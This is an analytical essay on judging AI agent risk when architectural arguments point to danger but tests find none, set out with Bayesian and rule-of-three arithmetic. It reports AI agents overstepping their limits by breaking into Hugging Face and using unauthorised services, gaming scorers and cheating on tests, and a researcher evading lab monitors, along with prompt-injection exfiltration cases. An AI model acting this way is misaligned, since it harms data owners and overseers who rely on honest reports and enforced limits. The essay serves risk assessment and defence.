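# When architectural arguments should outweigh failed attempts to demonstrate AI risk

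## Two ways of arguing that an AI system is dangerous

Before a company or government deploys an AI system, somebody has to judge whether it could cause serious harm. That judgement can rest on observation, when a tester or user has seen the system do something harmful. It can also rest on reasoning about what the system has access to, what it is able to do and what would stop it from causing harm. The two often agree, but the judgement is hard when the reasoning points to danger and people have tried to produce the harm and failed.

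Suppose a company puts an AI agent (a language model connected to tools that let it act) in charge of a busy shared mailbox. The agent reads all incoming mail, even from strangers. It can open the company's files, including confidential contracts and personnel records, and send messages to any address without human approval. Before launch, the company's testers spend a week e-mailing the agent instructions to pass on confidential files, and they check everything it sends. No file leaves the company. Is the agent safe to use?

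*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gives grounds for judging an agent unsafe without looking at its test results. On this view, any agent that combines private data, text from untrusted people and a way to communicate with the outside is exposed to data theft. This is because the operator's instructions and a stranger's e-mail reach the language model as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions are whose. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit this.

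The same reasoning underlies Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which starts from a hypothetical "Email-Bot" with almost the same access as the company's agent. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must work under supervision. Removing any one property makes the attack fail, which can be worked out without observing a leak. If Email-Bot reads mail only from trusted senders, the attacker's text never reaches it. If it has no private data, an attacker who gets in finds nothing worth stealing. If a person checks each draft to an unfamiliar recipient, the stolen data stays in the drafts folder.

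### The terms, applied to the mail agent

Reasoning of this kind is an architectural argument. It uses a system's access, its abilities and the barriers around it, rather than a demonstration, to argue that the system is dangerous or safe. "Architecture" here means the whole arrangement around the model, whereas machine-learning researchers use the word for the internal design of a neural network. For the mail agent, this includes the mailbox, the file store, the sending tool, any filters, and the person who decides whether to approve a message. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, uses the word in much the same way in asking developers to include the "system architecture" in their risk assessments. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) draws the boundary wider still, to include models,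 ordinary software and the people who review flagged output.

An affordance is an action open to a system because of the tools, data, permissions and contacts that people have given it. The term comes from the psychologist James Gibson. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a chair, which affords sitting to an adult and climbing to a toddler. The mail agent has the affordance of sending a personnel record to a stranger, which the same model lacks in a chat window without tools. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition that treats permissions separately. Under that definition, the sending tool is an affordance, while a rule that the agent may write only to existing customers limits its permissions. The broader definition is enough for asking whether a leak is possible, since either a missing tool or an enforced rule would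 prevent one.

An AI system has an affordance whether or not it ever uses it. The scoring guide in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) rates the affordances in test scenarios from 1, for a purely advisory conversation, to 10, for broad and direct power to act, and scorers must disregard what the model did with that power. A high score does not necessarily mean more danger, because extra resources can be irrelevant to the harm or can help with checking and recovery, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. For example, a tool that let the mail agent look up whether a sender is really a customer would probably make it safer. The same paper also warns that operators may expand a system's role after launch, so the limits during testing are incomplete evidence about the limits a year later.

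Capability is what a system can do when someone gets it to try its best. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition that a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). The mail agent's competence is barely in doubt, because the company bought it to find files, attach them and send them to outside addresses, and a thief needs no further skill from it. For other dangers, such as help towards a biological weapon, the argument may be entirely about whether the model has the ability at all.

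Propensity is what a system tends to do when left to act. The testers were mainly probing the mail agent's tendency to carry out instructions in a stranger's e-mail. A system's capabilities don't fully determine how it will behave. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) introduced tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on subjects one knows nothing about. Among models with similar capabilities, differences in propensity predicted differences in task performance. A model can also have too much of a propensity or too little, so the test items in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) have both an upper and a lower bound. The mail agent can likewise be too obedient or not obedient enough, because thieves and honest customers both make requests by e-mail, and an agent that ignored every request would be useless.

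*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that assessors need to know a system's capabilities to identify certain hazards, and its propensities to judge how likely those capabilities are to cause harm.

A demonstration is an observed instance of the harm or of the dangerous ability, in a test or in the world. It would have been a demonstration if the agent had sent a salary list to one of the testers, or if it had written the message and attached the list but an outgoing filter had blocked it. Safety engineers call the second case a near miss, and the absence of harm does not make it evidence of safety.

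Demonstrations on other people's systems need more careful interpretation. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) describes three ways an e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, leak data without the user clicking anything. The victim did not have to open the message, according to *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), and the attacks got past Microsoft's defences against prompt injection. Microsoft has since fixed all three vulnerabilities. The attacks demonstrate that Copilot was vulnerable at the time, and they supply a premise for the architectural argument about the company's mail agent: a similar arrangement failed in a major product, a year after a similar flaw was disclosed there. Whether this agent, with its own model and filters, would fail in the same way remains open.

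Two further facts strengthen that premise. Willison lists fourteen earlier cases between April 2023 and February 2025, in products from Google, Amazon, Slack and others, and says the vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes changed the system around the model but left the model about as likely to follow stray instructions as before. Attackers also use the method outside laboratories. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing e-mails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human users.

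A null result means that testers looked for a danger and did not find it. The company's week of testing produced one. A week of ordinary business without a leak would be much weaker evidence, because perhaps nobody tried to cause one. Even a determined search covers only what the searchers thought of. The Singapore Consensus mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions whenever a user asked in Morse code, a flaw people discovered only after the system's release. Language models also vary from run to run, so an e-mail that failed once may work when sent again.

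The strength of a null result as evidence depends heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, fine-tuning (additional training) and effort that testers use to find out the most an attacker could get out of the agent. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which includes the Commission's chapter, sets a useful standard. Developers who sign it commit to matching the skill of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and to testing it with the tools it will have in actual use. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by a model in a test. The company would fall short of this standard if its testers tried only a few variations on one blunt request, when a thief could keep rewriting the message for months. It would also fall short if they ran the agent on a folder of dummy files with the sending tool switched off.

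### Where the disagreement lies

An argument for danger may be present or absent, and so may a demonstration, which gives four combinations.

| | Someone has demonstrated the harm | Nobody has demonstrated the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **There is a good argument for danger** | Copilot before Microsoft's repairs | The mail agent after its week of testing |
| **There is no good argument for danger** | A mail sorter without file access gives away a salary, because someone had pasted it into the sorter's instructions | A mail sorter with no access to files and no way to send anything |

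Copilot before the repairs is an easy case because argument and observation agree. The sorter that gives away a salary is embarrassing but also easy, because the observation overrides the argument and the engineers look for the route they overlooked. The sorter that has no files and cannot send gives no particular reason to fear a data thief, though it may still go wrong in other ways. Meta warns that its rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes, and that a design that satisfies the rule can fail when a user blindly approves a warning. People can argue about severity and cost in any of these cases, but they argue about whether to believe in the danger only in the case of the mail agent, where there is a good argument for danger but an attempt to demonstrate it has failed.

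There are two opposite mistakes to avoid here. One is to conclude that a system is safe because nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The company would make this mistake if it launched the agent on the basis of the test week alone, since the testers learned only that certain messages did not work on certain days. The Singapore Consensus said in 2025 that tests were "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour". Percentages can make the mistake easier to make. Willison complains about filters advertised as catching 95 percent of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose first message fails can send another.

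The opposite mistake is to infer "it will" from "it could". Willison comes close to this when he writes that an attacker can "easily" trick any agent with the three properties. The properties show that an attack is possible, but how often it succeeds depends on the model, the filters and the attacker's persistence. The Copilot flaws were real, yet Cato, the security firm whose researchers found them, knows of no customer they affected. This is some evidence that possible harms do not always become actual ones, but not strong evidence, because a victim could easily miss a theft that requires no click. Someone who makes this mistake also has no use for testing, and it ought to cause some discomfort that even a week of skilful failed attacks would not change their mind.

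### How likely, how costly, and who has to show it

Much of the disagreement over such cases comes from treating three separate questions as one: how probable a leak is, whether it is probable enough to act on, and whether the people who want to launch the agent or the people who want to hold it back must supply the evidence.

The agent's access, the history of similar products and the week of testing are all evidence about the probability of a leak, and what the testing adds can be quantified. How much anyone would mind a leak doesn't change that probability, but it does affect what to do about it. The company's head of security and its sales director may agree exactly on the chance of a leak in the coming year and still disagree about the launch, because one is thinking of the personnel records and the other of customers who wait four days for a reply. If the files held only published brochures,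 the same probability would trouble neither of them. The probability needed to justify a precaution also depends on how much the precaution would disrupt the work. A fairly small chance of a leak could justify having a person approve messages to new addresses, which takes a little time each day, but scrapping the agent would require a larger chance.

People can decide who must supply the evidence before anyone has estimated a probability, as Meta's rule shows. Under that rule, an agent with all three properties works under supervision by default, until someone has evidence that research has made it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. The Commission's chapter likewise gives the precautionary principle an important role where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment. The principle guides decisions made in ignorance and is not evidence that harm is more likely.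 Clymer and colleagues recommend dividing the work differently, with regulators reviewing a "risk case" for the system's danger alongside the developer's case for its safety.

The sales director's objection that nobody has produced a leak could mean that a leak is unlikely, that the risk is too small to justify a delay, or that the security team should have proved its point by now. The week of testing is some evidence that a leak is unlikely, but it has no bearing on how valuable the personnel records are or which department has the burden of proof.

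## The argument from access and ability, premise by premise

The head of security wants to hold the mail agent back even though a week of testing turned up nothing. The full case for doing so has five premises:

1. The system has access to something that matters.
2. It has the ability to misuse that access.
3. Something could set the misuse off: an attacker, an error or a goal of the system's own.
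4. No barrier would reliably stop the misuse.
5. The harm would be serious.

The argument is easy to overrate because all five premises have to be true, so it can be more likely wrong than right even if no premise is obviously weak. If each premise has an 80 percent chance of being true given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

The assumption about earlier premises can instead raise the figure. Suppose the model ignores nine in ten malicious e-mails and an outgoing filter catches nine in ten leaks. If their failures are unrelated, one malicious e-mail in a hundred leaks a file. But the filter may itself be a language model, and wording that confuses the first model may well confuse the second. In that case the figure could be close to one in ten.

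### The lethal trifecta, applied to the mail agent

Willison's three ingredients supply most of the first three premises. The private data is what needs protecting, the outward channel gives the agent a way to misuse it, and the untrusted content gives an attacker a way to trigger that misuse.

The evidence for access is in the agent's settings. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) distinguishes what can reach the agent from what the agent could reach after an attack, including tools, data, credentials and services. The mail agent could reach contracts and personnel records. The sales director could object that the agent may be able to reach less than its settings permit, because the file store may have finer access restrictions of its own. That is a good reason to inspect the running system instead of the design document, but the running system can also be more exposed than its owners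 think. Salesforce, which makes software for sales teams, limited the web addresses its pages could load images from, but one of the approved addresses had expired. Willison reports that researchers registered that address and received customer data there.

The agent's ability needs little proof here, because its job is to find and send files. Nobody has shown that it can steal a file without being noticed, but this harm doesn't require that. A single message is enough to send out the personnel records, and catching the theft the next morning doesn't get them back.

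The third premise depends on how language models treat text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them. Engineers fixed this with queries that stop the database from reading a visitor's text as a command. They can't build the same division into a language model, because it receives everything as a single sequence. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

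This establishes that a stranger's e-mail could set off a leak, but almost any system could misbehave under some input. *The Framing Gap* (2026) measured how often text from an attacker made a tool-using agent disclose a secret that it had instructions to protect. The rate depended on the model, the system around it and above all the attack. Attacks that already worked were easy to reword and nearly always worked again, while all 130 attempts built around a new mechanism failed. According to the paper, such rates partly reflect the wordings its researchers chose. So part of the premise follows from the design, but only tests can establish the rest, and an argument that skips them should not put a number on the risk.

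Errors are a separate trigger that requires no attacker. For example, the agent might attach the wrong Ms Smith's file to a reply. Defences against prompt injection don't prevent this kind of mistake.

Most of the dispute in 2026 has been about the fourth premise. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which an automatic check, instead of the user, decides whether to allow an action. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, relays the company's evidence for it. An outside firm tried 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent models. In a separate study of 1,053 paid developers, a clearly dangerous command was swapped into each session, and only 13.6 percent refused to approve it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those commands.

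These results weaken any claim that automatic checks are useless. They also count against having a person approve the mail agent's messages to new addresses, which looked like an obvious remedy. Approving commands in a coding session differs from approving e-mails, but someone who does either all day is likely to tire of reading what they approve.

Later the same month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode, as described in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). The samples were small. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (Crosley, 2026) reports that two versions of the attack succeeded in three of five runs each, and a third in four of five. These results did not contradict the 720 failures, because the earlier evaluation had measured a different kind of attack. Rehberger's was not a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed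 a malicious instruction from a web page. The fourth premise covers both kinds of attack.

A barrier has to be more reliable against an attacker than against honest mistakes, because an attacker can keep trying. A filter that works 99 times in 100 is excellent against mistakes, but if an attacker makes a hundred independent attempts, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one message gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attackers can't retry so freely, since failures leave traces. David C therefore advises operators to log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably have to refine the attack and may give it away early.

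A fixed rule that doesn't depend on a model's judgement avoids this arithmetic. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, introduced in 2026, restricts outgoing network requests. Malicious text can still reach the model and distort its answers, but using it to extract data is much harder. Fixed rules can also have gaps. In July 2026 Willison described one in the rule limiting which web pages Anthropic's assistant could open, which a researcher had used to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic tightened the rule, which is a more durable fix than training a model to spot malicious text.

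The trifecta doesn't cover the fifth premise, because an agent can have all three ingredients and still have access to nothing more sensitive than brochures. David C proposes taking the worst case to be whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. For the mail agent, that means exposing every personnel record in the file store. The harm so far has been milder, and Willison told The Economist in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". The worst case is an upper limit, so it would be a mistake to plan as if it were the average. OpenAI's security chief similarly recommends Lockdown Mode for people whose work or data puts them at higher risk, and says it is "not meant for everyone".

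### METR's assessment of the companies' own agents

The mail agent's main danger is an outsider who tricks it. The argument is harder to make when the worry is what an agent might do unprompted. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this case in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report covered the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work, including models they had not released. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For instance, an agent working for an engineer might use the engineer's account to start more agents on the company's computers.

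Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their secrets it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Means corresponds to the premise about ability, motive to the premise about triggers, and opportunity to the premises about access and barriers.

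To assess means, METR drew on six benchmarks (four of them its own), eight open-ended challenges and what the companies said about everyday use. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) reports that a METR researcher wrote 16 good and 16 bad strategies for getting around Anthropic's monitoring, and the company's best internal models were barely better than chance at telling them apart. It also reports that agents trying to hide suspicious commands encoded them in ways that made them stand out more.

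The evidence on motive came mostly from cheating. METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies and its own tests, and rated each for how far the agent overstepped its instructions and how much it tried to hide. On one hard programming task, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 tried to cheat about 80 percent of the time. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular older model but found that the account had run out of credit. It reasoned that the scoring program would check only the output, so it searched online for a free model and used that instead. 80,000 Hours connects this behavior to rogue deployments by pointing out that agents usually work under limits on computing power, so taking more would help them finish the job.

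METR gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment (behaviour that departs from what the developers intend) or to benchmarks of how models tend to behave. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. Ajeya Cotra, who helped lead the work, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A model that does well on an alignment benchmark may only have learned in training to do well on such benchmarks.

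*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures the real issues. This seems right as a complaint about vocabulary, and the same complaint could be made about "motive". But the third premise requires only something that would set off the misuse, not a resentful machine, and training that rewards the appearance of success is enough. Moody doesn't deny that agents have got out of their test environments and broken into websites.

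One of those cases came soon after METR's report. OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to steal solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Cotra's later analysis, quoted in the newsletter Platformer, found that most of the agents involved were looking for information about the automatic scorer so they could undermine it. So an ordinary wish for a better score, or whatever in the model plays that part, was enough to lead to a real break-in.

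To assess opportunity, METR looked at permissions and monitoring. An agent often inherits the permissions of the employee it works for and acts without asking. Some especially valuable assets are better protected. For example, at Anthropic and OpenAI, two people must approve access to model weights, the files that contain the trained model. METR also placed a researcher, David Rein, inside Anthropic for three weeks to play the part of a hostile model. He could disable or fool the existing monitors with modest effort. But they would have caught him almost at once if they could have read his notes and brainstorming, and current models do their hard thinking in text that a monitor can read. Rein estimated that a misbehaving model trying to achieve anything substantial would be found out within days, or weeks at most.

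METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change substantially within months. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) was reporting that the labs could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their testing environments.

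The weak point in that argument was skill. The agents had plenty of access and a record of breaking rules under pressure, and one person could fool the monitors meant to stop them. But the agents were bad at covering their tracks, which limited the danger. This also matters for the fifth premise, because a small deployment does less harm if staff can find it and switch it off.

METR is unusually open about the limits of its procedure. Any company could have dropped out silently before approving the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise private details, and METR flagged these changes only when it judged the details highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central, and it avoided comparing companies, partly to protect its relationships with them. The companies saw a draft a week before publication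 but had no right to approve it.

If these limits distorted the result, they probably made the companies look better. The finding that small rogue deployments were plausible is therefore still credible, since it remained despite the redactions. The reassuring half of the result is more open to doubt. METR says it stands by both.

A developer can contest the argument one premise at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder forms. These claims address the premises about ability, trigger and barriers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked them from outside the company in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk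 Report*, but worked only from the company's internal version of the document. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

### Every employee with a key could steal

One objection is that the argument proves too much. A bookkeeper has access to the company's money and the ability to move it, temptation could lead to theft, and no control is perfect. The reasoning used against the mail agent would also imply that the company should lock out its bookkeeper, which nobody believes.

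Part of the answer is that the argument works for employees too. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases of theft and fraud by staff, with total losses above $3.4 billion. Fraud examiners estimate that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year. More than half the cases arose because controls were missing or somebody overrode them. Companies respond by requiring second signatures and audits, but they still give bookkeepers access to the accounts. Adding a barrier because a person or machine has the access and ability to do harm is not absurd, but the same argument doesn't show that theft is likely or that nobody should have access.

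Employers also have a long record of what goes wrong with people, which nobody yet has for AI agents. The median loss in ACFE's cases was $104,000, and a typical fraud ran for twelve months before anyone detected it. These figures come only from frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, and ACFE has no count of the employees who never stole anything, so they are a better guide to what fraud looks like than to how likely a given bookkeeper is to commit it. Employers can still use them to decide how much precaution to take. AI developers try to do something similar when they appeal to experience with their earlier models, as Anthropic does in its risk report, but the next model may be more capable and behave differently.

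A clean record is weak evidence even for people. In discussing the limits of background checks, ASIS International (2026) quotes a figure that only 4 percent of fraud cases involved someone with a previous fraud conviction, so most people who steal from an employer would have passed the check.

Employees also have a lot to lose if they are caught. Employers dismissed 68 percent of the perpetrators in ACFE's cases. They referred 54 percent of cases to law enforcement, and 72 percent of those referrals ended in a conviction. A company can retrain a model or switch it off, but nobody has established that this threat deters a model as the threat of prison deters an employee.

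Colleagues matter at least as much as punishment. Tips exposed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and more than half the tips came from employees. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in, by contrast, collaborated readily. According to Platformer, METR's search of the records found only three to six examples of an agent even briefly considering whether to alert a human.

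Independence seems the hardest difference to repair. If a hundred employees each have a 1 percent chance of stealing in a given year and decide independently, one will steal on average, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. If a hundred copies of one model share a 1 percent chance of having a flaw that makes every copy steal, the average is still one thief, but there is a 1 percent chance that all hundred steal. ACFE's figures suggest that thieves take more when they work together. Frauds by three or more people had a median loss of $324,000, compared with $55,000 for frauds by one person.

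Real copies do not behave identically, since they work on different tasks and their output varies from run to run. But an experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) suggests how strongly the same instruction can influence many of them. The researchers gave agents programming problems with a faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent did so anyway. In teams, 33 percent did so in the first round, before any agent could have seen a teammate's work. The researchers traced the difference to a single sentence, which told the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When they gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. More than half still followed the rule, so the copies did not all respond the same way, but an innocuous line in a staff handbook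 seems unlikely to have such an effect on a hundred bookkeepers.

Many of the controls that make the risk from employees tolerable depend on employees being independent of one another. For example, requiring a second signature adds little if the second signatory is a copy of the first. AI companies generally use their own models to monitor their own models, so this is a practical concern. They can reduce it by planting examples of known misconduct and checking whether the monitor reports them, a test used in control evaluations.

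Copying also has an advantage. A bank that questions one cashier learns little about the others, but a company that thoroughly tests one copy of a model learns something about all of them, and one repair can reach every copy within a day. Employers have evidence about people's conduct to weigh against the bare possibility of theft, whereas someone has to gather that evidence for an AI agent. The employee comparison shows this difference in evidence, not that an AI agent is more dangerous than a person with the same key.

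### What inspection can settle

Some of that gathering means reading settings and some means running tests. The division cuts across the premises.

| Premise | What inspection can settle | What needs measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Which files, accounts and machines the agent's credentials open | Whether supposedly closed routes are closed in practice |
| Ability | Whether the agent has a tool for sending files or starting new agents | Whether the model can plan, hide its actions and recover from mistakes |
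| Trigger | Whether strangers' text reaches the model | How often the model obeys it, or cheats when a task is too hard |
| Barriers | Whether a fixed rule covers the route | How often a filter, a monitor or a tired reviewer misses something |
| Harm | What is in the files | How much damage would happen before anyone noticed |

Inspection can also go wrong. Engineers have run evaluations that they wrongly believed were offline, and Salesforce's list of approved addresses would have looked fine to anyone who didn't check who owned them. But once an inspector has established that the mail agent can open the personnel folder, no number of failed attacks will change that. The company's week of testing belongs in the right-hand column, under the trigger and, if the testers had the sending tool switched on, also under the barriers.

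The two examples also differ in how quickly they go out of date. The case against the mail agent rests mostly on its permissions, so it will hold until somebody changes them or builds a better barrier. METR's reassurance about large rogue deployments rested on measurements of how clumsy the agents were in early 2026, so a more skilful model could overturn it even with the same permissions.

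## How much a failed attempt proves

The sales director wants to launch the mail agent because a week of attacks produced no leak. If a leak would have raised people's estimate of the agent's risk, a week without one has to lower it, if only slightly, because the estimate before the test is an average of the two estimates people would hold after it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. The head of security's reply that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore wrong if taken literally.

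The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" using the example of fossils. If two species have a common ancestor, animals intermediate between them may have left fossils, so an expedition that finds none has some evidence against the common ancestor. This evidence is weak because few animals leave fossils, and the expedition would probably have found none even if the ancestor existed. Sober therefore reads the slogan charitably, as saying that absence of evidence is usually not very much evidence of absence. It is no evidence at all only when the test was equally likely to find nothing either way, for example because the testers had left the sending tool switched off.

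Sober also holds that people should judge by the fullest description of what they observed. "We found no intermediate fossils" leaves out the fossils that the expedition did find, which may support the opposite conclusion. "No file left the company" can likewise leave out what the agent did. Suppose the logs show that the agent opened the personnel folder eleven times at a tester's request, attached a file each time, and failed only because the tester's address contained a typing error. The full record is then evidence that the agent is dangerous, even though the one-line report suggests that it is safe.

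### From a clean week to a probability

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form, it is a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of something are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 30 percent corresponds to odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The old odds describe what people believed before the test, and for the mail agent they come from the architectural argument. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the system is dangerous, divided by its probability if the system is safe. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, a ratio below 1 favours safety and a ratio above 1 favours danger. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

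Suppose the architectural argument gives an illustrative 30 percent chance that the agent has a serious flaw. Suppose also that the testers' blunt e-mails had a 23 percent chance of causing a leak if the flaw exists, and no chance if it doesn't. A week without a leak then had a probability of 0.77 with the flaw and 1 without it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.77. Multiplying the prior odds of 0.43 by 0.77 gives new odds of 0.33, so the head of security's estimate falls from 30 percent to about 25 percent.

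A better test would move both of them further. Suppose the company hires attackers who can extract a file from nine in ten flawed agents and who raise false alarms on one in ten sound ones. If they report nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The odds fall from 0.43 to 0.048, and the probability of a serious flaw falls to about 4.5 percent.

| Probability of a flaw before the test | After a weak test finds nothing (ratio 0.77) | After a strong test finds nothing (ratio 1/9) |
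|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 25% | 4.5% |
| 90% | 87% | 50% |

Someone might start at 90 percent because thieves had just robbed another company through an agent with the same model, tools and filter. The strong test would only bring that person down to 50 percent. Someone who starts at 5 percent because of a vague worry would have little reason for concern after the same test. The head of security and the sales director may never agree on the starting figure, but they can agree on the likelihood ratio, so it is useful for testers to report it.

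Likelihood ratios from independent tests multiply, so nine weeks of weak testing would together provide slightly more evidence than the strong test. But each week would need an independent 23 percent chance of exposing the flaw, and sending the same e-mails nine times would not provide that.

### Zero failures in *n* attempts

Testers often don't know the likelihood ratio, but they know how many attempts they made. From that number they can work out which failure rates would make it surprising to see no failures.

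Suppose each attempt has the same probability *p* of causing a leak, and the attempts are independent. One attempt passes without a leak with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts in a row do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still gives a clean record 5 percent of the time, set this equal to 0.05 and take natural logarithms:

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

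This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. If the company's testers sent 60 hostile e-mails without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/60, or 5 percent. An agent with a 5 percent leak rate would protect personnel records poorly, since a thief who sent fourteen messages would have a better than even chance of causing a leak.

The limit means that an agent with a true rate above 5 percent would have leaked at least once in 95 percent or more of such tests. It does not mean that this agent's rate has a 95 percent probability of being below 5 percent, because that probability also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test. The approximation is poor when *n* is very small. After five clean attempts it gives a limit of 60 percent, while the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives 45 percent.

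The standard textbook error bar works much worse here. Its width depends on the observed failure rate, so with no failures its width is zero, and a record of 0 in 60 appears to prove that the true rate is exactly zero. More generally, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) found that the usual error bars are generally far too narrow for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

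*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts for language models. A model that gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in one of these sets, AdvBench, has a harm rate below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174, at the same 95 percent level. But a model that gives a harmful answer to one in every 1,000 such prompts would still have a 59 percent chance of giving none on the test. A popular chatbot with that rate would give 1,000 harmful answers per million such requests.

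The chance of a clean record changes with the size of the test and the true rate of harm, as Kaur calculates:

| True rate of harm | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

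The largest of the eight sets has 2,100 prompts. Existing tests are therefore good enough to detect harms that occur once in 100 prompts, and Kaur argues against the growing view that safety benchmarks are worthless. But the tests would usually miss harms that occur once in 10,000 prompts.

### One failure against a clean record

Kaur shows that whether one observed failure should count for more than any number of passes depends on how common the harm is. Kaur compares the hypothesis that a model has a certain rate of harm with the hypothesis that it has half that rate, as it might after a round of safety training.

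When 520 prompts are used to compare harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of 0.77, the same as the company's weak test. A single harmful answer has a ratio of 1.54, a larger change in the opposite direction. The gap widens for rarer harms. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. At rates of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, one harmful answer provides 0.96 bits and a clean record only 0.04.

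With 520 prompts, a clean record becomes stronger evidence than a single failure once the higher rate passes about 1 in 750. If the two rates are 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000, for instance, a clean record divides the odds of the higher rate by 1.7, while a single failure multiplies them by only 1.2. A single failure barely distinguishes the two rates because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about once in 520 prompts, and one with the lower rate might easily do so too.

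In Kaur's headline example, a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure, but both favor the better model. The worse model should fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one two or three times, so a single failure is closer to what the better model would produce. The example does not show that a clean record could cancel out a failure that counts against the model.

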